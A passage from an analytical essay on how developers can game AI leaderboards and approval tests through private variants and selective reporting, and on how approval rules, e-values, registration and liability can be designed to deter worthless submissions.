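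They also tried it on the real site by submitting two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, one of Cohere's models, without telling the organisers. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, both serious contenders for release, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

Private variants also give developers data. When Cohere went from one variant to three, the share of the site's prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Those prompts are useful for training because users often repeat them. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

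To estimate how much such data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model. With no Arena data in the training mix, the model won 23.5% of its comparisons with Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts taken from the site. With 30% Arena data it won 42.7%, and with 70% it won 49.9%. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly, from 66.5% with no Arena data to 64.4% with 30% and 65.9% with 70%. We would expect this pattern from developers who invest in the test, although here researchers trained the models.

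Meta's public entry is more direct evidence. The organisers said that the Llama 4 Maverick model on the leaderboard was customised to optimise for human preference, and that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025).

### Luck or a better model?

Arena rejected much of the criticism. It replied that any developer may test as many variants as capacity allows, that the policy had been public since March 2024, and that it had helped Cohere test 9 unreleased models in 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. It objected that the training experiment doesn't show what would happen with human voters, because ArenaHard uses a language model as the judge. It also pointed out that the intervals around the two identical copies' scores overlap.

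A gap of 17 points between two identical copies is ordinary noise. Each score had a standard error of about 11 points, so such copies should differ by about 12 points on average. This noise supports the experiment's conclusion, because a developer who submits two copies and publishes the better score gains about 6 points on average without improving the system.

The main dispute is over how much a developer gains by picking the best of many variants. In Arena's simulation, the best of 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each gained about 11 points. Singh and colleagues give 18 for the same case, but their formula is an approximation that overestimates the gain. The standard error with 3,000 votes is 6.3 points, and the best of 50 equal candidates scores 2.25 standard errors too high on average, or about 14 points. So both sides roughly agree on how much luck contributes when the variants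 are identical.

Variants usually differ, and those differences produce the larger figures. *Feedback on Figure 7*, the organisers' technical note, objects that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between models, and that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. To separate the two, suppose the true scores of 50 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, an example that Singh and colleagues use. The winner will score about 47 points above the average variant. The share of that lead due to luck equals the share of the variance due to noise, which is $6.3^2/(20^2+6.3^2)$, or 9%, so about 4 of the 47 points come from luck and 43 from real differences.

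The organisers are therefore right that most of the gain in this case is a real gain in votes. A user who shares the voters' taste and gets the winning variant is better off. The proxy gap remains a problem, because a developer with 50 variants will find the one that appeals most to voters, and the GPT-4o update HH also appealed to users. Private testing also disadvantages rivals who didn't know they could do it, even if every published score is accurate.

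In October 2026, Arena reported that training the image model FLUX.2-dev on 5 million votes from Arena's users, along with written criteria, had moved the model to second place on its live leaderboard. Human voters decided that ranking, so the objection to ArenaHard doesn't apply, though image models may respond differently to this training than chatbots do.

### What the leaderboard has changed

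Singh and colleagues proposed five reforms. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, its policy as of October 2026, adopts one of them clearly:

| Proposed reform | Policy in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every variant's score and allow no retractions | Arena shares the results of anonymous tests privately, and developers can withdraw a variant |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Developers can test multiple variants, with no stated limit except the system's capacity |
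| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Arena reserves the right to retire models, with no quotas by licence |
| Show users the models whose scores are most uncertain | All public models typically have an equal chance of appearing, with adjustments |
| List every model removed | Arena keeps a public list of retired models |

Developers have less freedom once a model is public. They can't stop a test that has begun, and Arena will publish the result. To get a score at launch for a model that isn't yet generally available, a developer must confirm in writing that the tested version is the one it will release.

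Since September 2025, Arena has also marked scores based on votes from anonymous testing as "preliminary" until the model has enough new votes. Selection doesn't bias the new votes, but if Arena pools all votes equally, they reduce the old luck only gradually. With 3,000 old votes, adding 2,000 new ones would reduce 14 points of luck to about 9, and reducing it to 1 point would take about 40,000 new votes. Discarding the old votes would remove it immediately. Arena did something similar in July 2026, when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards from votes cast since the start of that month, although the changelog doesn't give a reason.

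Another change affects how much testing a developer should want. Arena used to rank a model by how many others were clearly better, given the confidence intervals. A, B and C would tie for first because their intervals overlap. A fourth candidate that scored 75 on 100 tasks would tie with them too, but with the same score on 2,500 tasks it would rank behind A and B. The method therefore favoured short tests, as the upper-bound rule does. In November 2025, Arena began sorting models by raw score and showing each model's best and worst plausible ranks. The order now follows the highest-score rule, but a cautious reader can use the worst rank instead.

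### Hidden variants defeat the lower bound too

Some leaderboards already publish a lower bound. LLM Stats subtracts three standard deviations from its estimate of each model's skill so that one lucky streak can't put a model at the top. This protects much less against a developer who makes many attempts in private.

Suppose a developer has 27 equally good variants, each with a true value of 77 and a standard error of 2. If the chooser deducts 2 standard errors from each score, the lower bound of any one variant averages 73. But the best of the 27 scores is too high by about 2 standard errors on average, so the lower bound that the developer publishes averages 77, which cancels the whole deduction. If the chooser deducts 3 standard errors, the developer needs about 450 variants to cancel it.

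Hidden variants reverse the incentive to test at length, so a developer gains more from many short tests than from one long test, as it would under the highest-score rule. Suppose a developer can run 10,000 tasks in total and all its variants have a true score of 80. If it runs them all on one variant, the standard error is 0.4 and the lower bound averages 79.2. If it runs 200 tasks on each of 50 variants, each score has a standard error of 2.8, but the best lower bound averages about 81.

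A chooser who knows that there were 27 variants can deduct about 3.1 standard errors instead of 2, which restores the original error rate. The rule therefore depends on disclosure. Shrinkage doesn't solve the problem either. With a prior mean of 77 and a standard deviation of 2, a Bayesian chooser who sees the best of the 27 scores, about 81, will estimate 79. This halves the exaggeration but doesn't remove it. (If the variants were really different designs and the prior described them correctly, no correction would be necessary.)

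### When the chooser expects selection

A chooser who can't see the dropped attempts may still know that they exist. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2018) studies a researcher who collects $k$ results and shows an evaluator only the highest ones. It finds that the evaluator can be better off than if the researcher had shown the same number of results picked at random.

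Suppose a developer runs one candidate ten times on fresh tasks and reports the best score. If errors are normally distributed, that score is too high by 1.54 standard errors on average, but its standard deviation is only 0.59 standard errors. A chooser who knows there were ten runs can subtract the 1.54 and get a more precise estimate than the score from a single run. The best score is informative because a poor candidate will rarely do very well even once in ten attempts. Seeing all ten runs would still be better, since their average has a standard deviation of only 0.32 standard errors.

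The result depends on the kind of noise. If the errors follow an exponential distribution, which produces occasional very large overestimates, selection makes the evaluator worse off. Di Tillio and colleagues also show that selection makes no difference to the evaluator if the errors follow a Gumbel distribution. In that case, the researcher pays for extra trials, the evaluator fully corrects for them, and the researcher would have been better off committing to a single trial.

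The benefit also depends on knowing $k$. If a published score could be the only attempt or the best of 50, the right deduction could be anything from zero to 2.25 standard errors. If the chooser assumes ten runs, a developer that ran only one test still loses 1.54 standard errors. It can respond by running ten tests or by finding a way to prove that it ran only one, so honest developers have a reason to want a public register of attempts.

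Some developers might prefer to give up control of the evidence. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (2026) analyses a proposer who selects a policy from a set and a responder who accepts or rejects it. If the responder is bad enough at telling good policies from harmful ones, both do better when the policy is selected at random. A vendor selling to an inexperienced buyer may be in the same position, and could let an outside evaluator draw the test tasks at random.

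The biases from selective reporting by rivals can also cancel out. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) cites a 1996 result by Froeb and Kobayashi: a jury that takes each side's evidence at face value still reaches the decision it would have reached with full information, when both litigants produce evidence. Between two developers, the biases cancel only if both have similar opportunities to select. Suppose the developers of A and B each report the best of ten runs. With equal standard errors, both scores would be too high by the same amount on average, and the comparison would be fair. But A's standard error is 0.5 and B's is 2, so on average A's score would be too high by 0.8 points and B's by 3.1. The 2.3-point difference is larger than B's lead.

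## How should an approval rule be set when developers respond to it?

When developers compete for one place, each gains by beating the others. A regulator more often approves every product that meets a standard, and the standard affects which products developers submit. If passing by luck is valuable enough, developers will pay to test products they know to be worthless. Most of the products that pass may then be worthless, even if the test is sound.

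### When a worthless product is worth testing

Suppose a developer knows how good its product is and the chooser doesn't. The chooser announces a test, the developer decides whether to pay for it, and the product goes on sale if it passes. Call a product worthless if it is no better than what people already use. Let $p_0$ be the probability that a worthless product passes (the false-positive rate), $K$ the cost of the test, and $R$ the profit from approval before subtracting that cost. Testing a worthless product pays if

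$$p_0R-K>0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad R>\frac{K}{p_0}$$

With a 5% false-positive rate, it pays whenever approval is worth more than 20 times the cost of the test.

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a trial that costs $10 million and passes 5% of worthless drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company loses $5 million on average by testing a worthless drug, so companies test only effective ones. If approval is worth $1 billion, a company gains $40 million on average by testing a worthless drug. If companies then test 20 worthless drugs for every effective one, 56% of the drugs that pass will be worthless.

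Letting companies try again with a fresh trial makes the outcome worse, though it doesn't change the condition. A worthless drug needs 20 trials on average to pass, which cost $200 million in total. If approval is worth $1 billion, a company that keeps trying will eventually get it and make an average profit of $800 million.

### Letting developers choose how strict the test is

A chooser who doesn't know what approval is worth can't tell whether 5% is strict enough. Bates and colleagues propose capping the developer's profit according to the strength of its evidence. The developer picks a *licence function* $f$ from a menu, pays for the test, and may then earn at most $f(Z)$, where $Z$ is the test result. Worthless products are unprofitable if every function on the menu satisfies

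$$\mathrm{E}_0[f(Z)]\le K$$

The left side is the average cap for a worthless product. One function that meets the condition lets a product that passes a 5% test earn up to 20 times the cost of the test, and another lets a product that passes a 1% test earn up to 100 times the cost. If the menu contains every function that meets the condition, a developer with a good product and a market worth $R$ does best by choosing a test with a false-positive rate of $K/R$, so the chooser doesn't need to know $R$.

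The cap can also rise gradually. Dividing $f(Z)$ by $K$ gives an *e-value*, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when the product is worthless. Suppose the incumbent passes 75% of tasks and a developer bets that its candidate passes 80%. Starting from 1, we multiply by 0.80/0.75 for each task the candidate passes and by 0.20/0.25 for each it fails. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the average multiplier is at most 1.

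Candidate C's 80% on 100 tasks gives an e-value of 2, B's 81% on 385 tasks gives about 45, and A's 79% on 6,600 tasks gives several hundred billion. If each test had cost $10 million, the cap on earnings would be $20 million for C, about $450 million for B, and for A, an amount larger than any market.

Bates and colleagues prove that a menu has the best worst case for the chooser exactly when it makes worthless products unprofitable. In the worst case, nearly all potential applicants have worthless products. Maximin alone is a poor guide here too, since approving nothing also meets this condition. Bates and colleagues therefore recommend the largest menu that meets it, because it attracts the most developers with good products.

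An ordinary test also fails if the developer can watch the results arrive and stop at a lucky moment. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, extend the method to this case. They use a running e-value that, for a worthless product, has at most a 1 in 10 chance of ever reaching 10 and at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100. A regulator can then reward the developer at milestones. If entry costs $10 million, the regulator could let the developer earn $50 million when the e-value reaches 10 and another $500 million when it reaches 100. The average reward for a worthless product is then at most $50 million/10 + $500 million/100 = $10 million, which only covers the entry cost. In their model, the developer pays once at the start and further testing is free.

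Few regulators cap profits, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't. Bates and colleagues checked whether three simplified versions of its rules would deter a company from testing a placebo, assuming that the trials cost $50 million in total. Their figures imply these break-even points:

| Evidence required | Chance that a placebo passes | Profit above which testing a placebo pays |
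|---|---|---|
| Two successful trials | 0.0625% | $80 billion |
| One trial with a stricter threshold | 0.5% | $10 billion |
| At least one success in two trials | 4.94% | $1 billion |

The last rule is looser than the FDA's usual practice, but the agency approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one trial succeeded and another failed. The calculation leaves out lawsuits, damage to a company's reputation, and insurers' reluctance to pay for drugs with weak evidence.

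### Developers who aren't sure

Few developers know for certain that a product is worthless. Shi, Bates and Wainwright (2024), in *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents*, study developers who only have a private estimate. If a developer thinks its product is worthless with probability $q$, and a good product passes with probability $p_1$, testing is worthwhile when

$$\big[q\,p_0+(1-q)\,p_1\big]R\ge K \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q\le\frac{p_1R-K}{(p_1-p_0)R}$$

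So a developer's decision to run a trial is evidence of how likely it thinks its drug is to work. In the $100 million market, a company that knew its drug was worthless would stay out, but one that thought the chance of this was 93% or less would run the trial. If every applicant were at that limit, 47% of the drugs that passed would be worthless. To guarantee that at most 10% of approvals are worthless, the regulator would need a false-positive rate of about 1.1%. The entry condition is therefore only a minimum standard, and a chooser needs a stricter one when developers are unsure whether their products work.

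Risk aversion among developers helps the chooser, because a risk-averse developer must be more confident of passing before it will stake money on an evaluation. Shi and colleagues applied their bound to a drug worth $50 billion if effective and $800 million if not, with trials costing $200 million and a company worth $5 billion. Under the single-trial rule, up to 56% of approved drugs could be ineffective if companies are risk-neutral, but at most 31% if they are highly risk-averse. A regulator who overlooks risk aversion may set a threshold so strict that nobody applies.

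The theorem doesn't cover risk-seeking developers, but we can calculate what they would do. Take a developer with $20 million that can spend half of it on a test with a 5% false-positive rate:

| How the developer values final wealth | Profit at which it will test a worthless product |
|---|---|
| By its square root (risk-averse) | $852 million |
| In proportion (risk-neutral) | $200 million |
| By its square (risk-seeking) | $68 million |

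A company that will close without a successful product may act like the developer in the last row, because failing a test would leave it little worse off than not taking the test. A developer that benefits only from having the top model may act the same way. A regulator who assumes that developers are risk-neutral will be too lenient with both.

### When a threshold is too strict

A strict rule also discourages developers with good products. Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, count a good product that nobody submits as an error, just like a good product that fails. In their model, developers know how good their products are and choose how many people to test them on.

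A product exactly as good as the existing one has the same chance of passing however long the trial is, so its developer would run the shortest trial allowed. That developer breaks even when the false-positive rate equals the cost of that trial divided by the revenue from approval, which Hossain and colleagues call the critical threshold. Below this threshold, only developers of better products apply, so the regulator approves no inferior ones, and making the rule even stricter only loses good products. Above it, loosening the rule increases bad approvals but continues to reduce the number of good products missed. The best threshold is therefore never below the critical one.

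A regulator who looks only at applicants may misread the effect of loosening a strict rule. Developers whose products are only slightly better start to apply, and many of those products fail. The failure rate among good applicants can therefore rise even though the total number of missed good products falls.

This result depends heavily on developers knowing the quality of their products. Just below the critical threshold, Hossain and colleagues' model has no bad approvals, while Shi and colleagues' bound allows nearly all approvals to be bad, because developers who are almost sure that their products are worthless will still apply. Real developers are somewhere in between, since they learn a lot from internal tests but not everything.

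Hossain and colleagues estimated critical thresholds from public figures on drug costs and revenues, and found that 5% was about right for drugs with median revenue. For a cancer drug that would earn about $5 billion, the critical threshold was between 10% and 20%, which suggests that a 5% rule keeps out some effective drugs with modest sales. But the FDA normally expects two successful trials, a much stricter standard than a single 5% test, so the 5% result is weak evidence about the agency's actual rules.

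The estimates also include the cost of developing the drug, which has a median of about $650 million for cancer drugs. A company deciding whether to start a project should count that cost, but a company with an abandoned drug has already paid it. If only a $50 million trial remains, the critical threshold for a $5 billion drug is 1%.

### Paying teams for launches

Inside a company, the chooser may be a manager, and the developer may be a product team whose pay depends on launches. *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies contracts with two parts. The *launch bonus* is a fixed payment if a feature passes a noisy experiment, and the *value share* is a fraction of what the feature turns out to be worth. If the feature does harm, the team owes money under the value share, but *limited liability* caps the amount.

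Without a cap, a value share gives the team the right incentive. Suppose an experiment costs $75,000, of which 15% is the team's own effort. If the team also gets 15% of the value and the company keeps the rest, the team's expected gain is always 15% of the total expected gain, so it runs exactly the experiments that are worth running.

A launch bonus must be large before it pays a team to test a worthless feature, although the usual objection to such bonuses is that they reward false positives. A worthless feature passes a conventional test only 2.5% of the time, so the bonus would have to be more than 40 times the team's own cost, or $450,000 here. A much smaller bonus may be enough to make the team test features efficiently. Suppose that a feature either works, with a probability of 60%, or has no effect, and that the experiment's standard error is $87,500. With a bonus of about $29,000,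 the team will test only features that would be worth at least $200,000 if they worked, which is the efficient choice.

The bonus can also leave more for the company. If a feature would be worth $300,000, the team can expect about $17,000 from the bonus, compared with $25,000 from a 15% share. Under both contracts, better features earn the team more because they pass more often, but under the value share the payment also grows with the feature's value. In this example, the bonus guarantees the company at least 91% of the achievable profit, and the value share guarantees 85%. Liu and colleagues prove that a pure launch bonus gives the best such guarantee when a feature that doesn't work is worth zero. This case is realistic because Berman and Van den Bulte estimate that about 70% of tested changes have no effect.

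The answer changes if a feature is probably valuable but could do harm. A very harmful feature almost always fails the experiment, but a moderately harmful one sometimes passes, and limited liability protects the team from part of the loss. If the cap on the team's losses is very low, none of these contracts guarantees the company any share of the achievable profit. With a moderate cap, only a mixture of bonus and value share can provide a guarantee, and with a high cap, only a value share can.

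The best contract also depends on what the team privately knows. Liu and colleagues show that if the team could know almost any distribution of outcomes, no contract of this kind works for every worthwhile experiment. A guarantee is possible if it covers only experiments with a large enough expected gain, and the best contract then uses both payments.

A bonus that works now may stop working when experiments get cheaper. With a $29,000 bonus, testing a worthless feature earns the team about $730 on average. If AI tools cut the team's cost per test below $730, the team will profit from testing worthless features in bulk unless the company also cuts the bonus.

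### What is different about AI releases

By the time a developer evaluates a model, it has already paid for training, so the cost of entry includes only the evaluation and any delay. If the evaluation costs $10,000 and approval is worth $100 million, the false-positive rate must be below 1 in 10,000 to make submitting a worthless candidate unprofitable. If sampling error is the only problem, meeting that threshold takes only about 3.4 times as many tasks as a 5% rule, with the same 80% chance that a good candidate passes.

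Adding tasks doesn't fix the proxy gap, though. If a flaw in the test gives a worthless candidate a 1% chance of passing, a longer test can't reduce that chance below 1%. To deter developers from submitting worthless candidates, the chooser would then have to raise the cost of an attempt to at least $1 million, perhaps by charging a fee. A fee that large would also exclude universities and small companies whose models might be good but earn little.

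Hidden variants also raise the false-positive rate, but e-values are easy to correct for this if the chooser knows how many variants there were. If all 27 variants are worthless, the sum of their e-values has an expected value of at most 27. The largest e-value can't exceed that sum, so dividing it by 27 gives a valid e-value again.

Approval rules with several requirements can also fail when a service combines models. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, study when a regulator can design licences that attract all compliant providers and deter all others. Suppose the regulator requires at least 70% on both coding and legal questions. One model scores 90% on coding and 60% on law, and another scores the reverse, so neither complies. A service that sends each request to one of the two at random scores 75% on both subjects and does comply.

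No licence based on these results can attract the compliant service while deterring both non-compliant models. The service's average payment is halfway between theirs, so if neither model can recover the entry fee, the service can't either. Apart from a technical condition, perfect screening is possible only if every random mixture of non-compliant systems also counts as non-compliant. Rules that set a separate minimum score for each subject usually violate this requirement. A minimum average score would meet it, but would let a good result in one subject make up for a bad one in another.

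A stricter test of usefulness also doesn't protect people other than the buyer, since an AI system that helps criminals break into computers may be useful enough to deserve to pass. Even a separate safety test can miss rare harm, so Liu and colleagues' assumption that very harmful features nearly always fail is much less reliable here.

A developer that approves its own releases also chooses the false-positive rate, so the entry condition no longer restrains it. The condition still applies to teams inside the company, but the managers who reward those teams have no automatic reason to count harm to outsiders.

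### Registration and disclosure

If a developer can choose among five independent ways of analysing its results after seeing them, a nominal 5% false-positive rate becomes 23%. Testing a worthless product is then profitable if approval is worth more than 4.4 times the cost of the test, rather than more than 20 times. Registering the analysis in advance removes this freedom. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends that developers register the types of harm they will test for, the failure rates they aim to detect, how they will sample cases, and what results would change the decision.

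*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological dangers, asks developers to state what evidence would have changed their conclusions. For full credit, they must also state whether they registered those interpretations publicly or with a credible third party. A reporting standard is easier to adopt than a legal requirement, but developers can decline to follow it.

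Registration is still uncommon in AI research. *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI research venues don't require it, and that researchers in other fields generally recommend it even though it adds stress and makes projects longer. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026), researchers tested 14 existing models, registered their full protocol on 25 March 2026, and then applied it to six models that four companies released later. They couldn't have adjusted the protocol to suit models that didn't exist yet. A developer, however, can adjust its next model to suit a protocol it has already registered, so it should register the method while an independent body keeps the test questions secret.

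Registering one evaluation doesn't reveal how many others a developer ran. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends that reviewers ask how many configurations researchers tested, and a regulator could similarly require developers to report every variant they tested. Developers have a reason to leave some out, so the regulator needs a way to check the reports. If an outside evaluator runs all the official tests on secret questions, it can count the attempts itself and charge for each one. A developer could still practise on similar questions, but couldn't retry the official test without the evaluator knowing.

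*Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) proposes offering a menu of tests at different costs, so that the developer's choice reveals something about private beliefs it wouldn't volunteer. Using this for AI releases would require an approval body that controls the tests and can enforce their prices.

### Independent tests and liability

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* argues that better methods cannot remove a developer's conflict of interest, so it also calls for independent evaluation. Outside evaluators would judge whether a test is large, varied and realistic enough to support the developer's claim. They need the power to reject a poor design before testing starts.

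Liability reduces the profit from a bad approval. If a harmful system would cost its developer $D$ in expected damages once it is on sale, submitting it pays only if

$$p_0(R-D)>K$$

Suppose approval is worth $1 billion to a developer, the system would do $5 billion of harm, and the developer has a 30% chance of having to pay for it. Expected damages are $1.5 billion, so the developer has no reason to seek approval, however lenient the test. But if the developer could pay at most $2 billion, expected damages would be only $600 million. If the test costs $10 million and has a 5% false-positive rate, submitting the system would then earn the developer $10 million on average.

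Compulsory insurance would make more money available for victims and give insurers their own reasons to examine the evidence before a system is released. Liability also requires victims to show which system harmed them, which is especially difficult when a developer has published a model's weights and thousands of people run their own copies.
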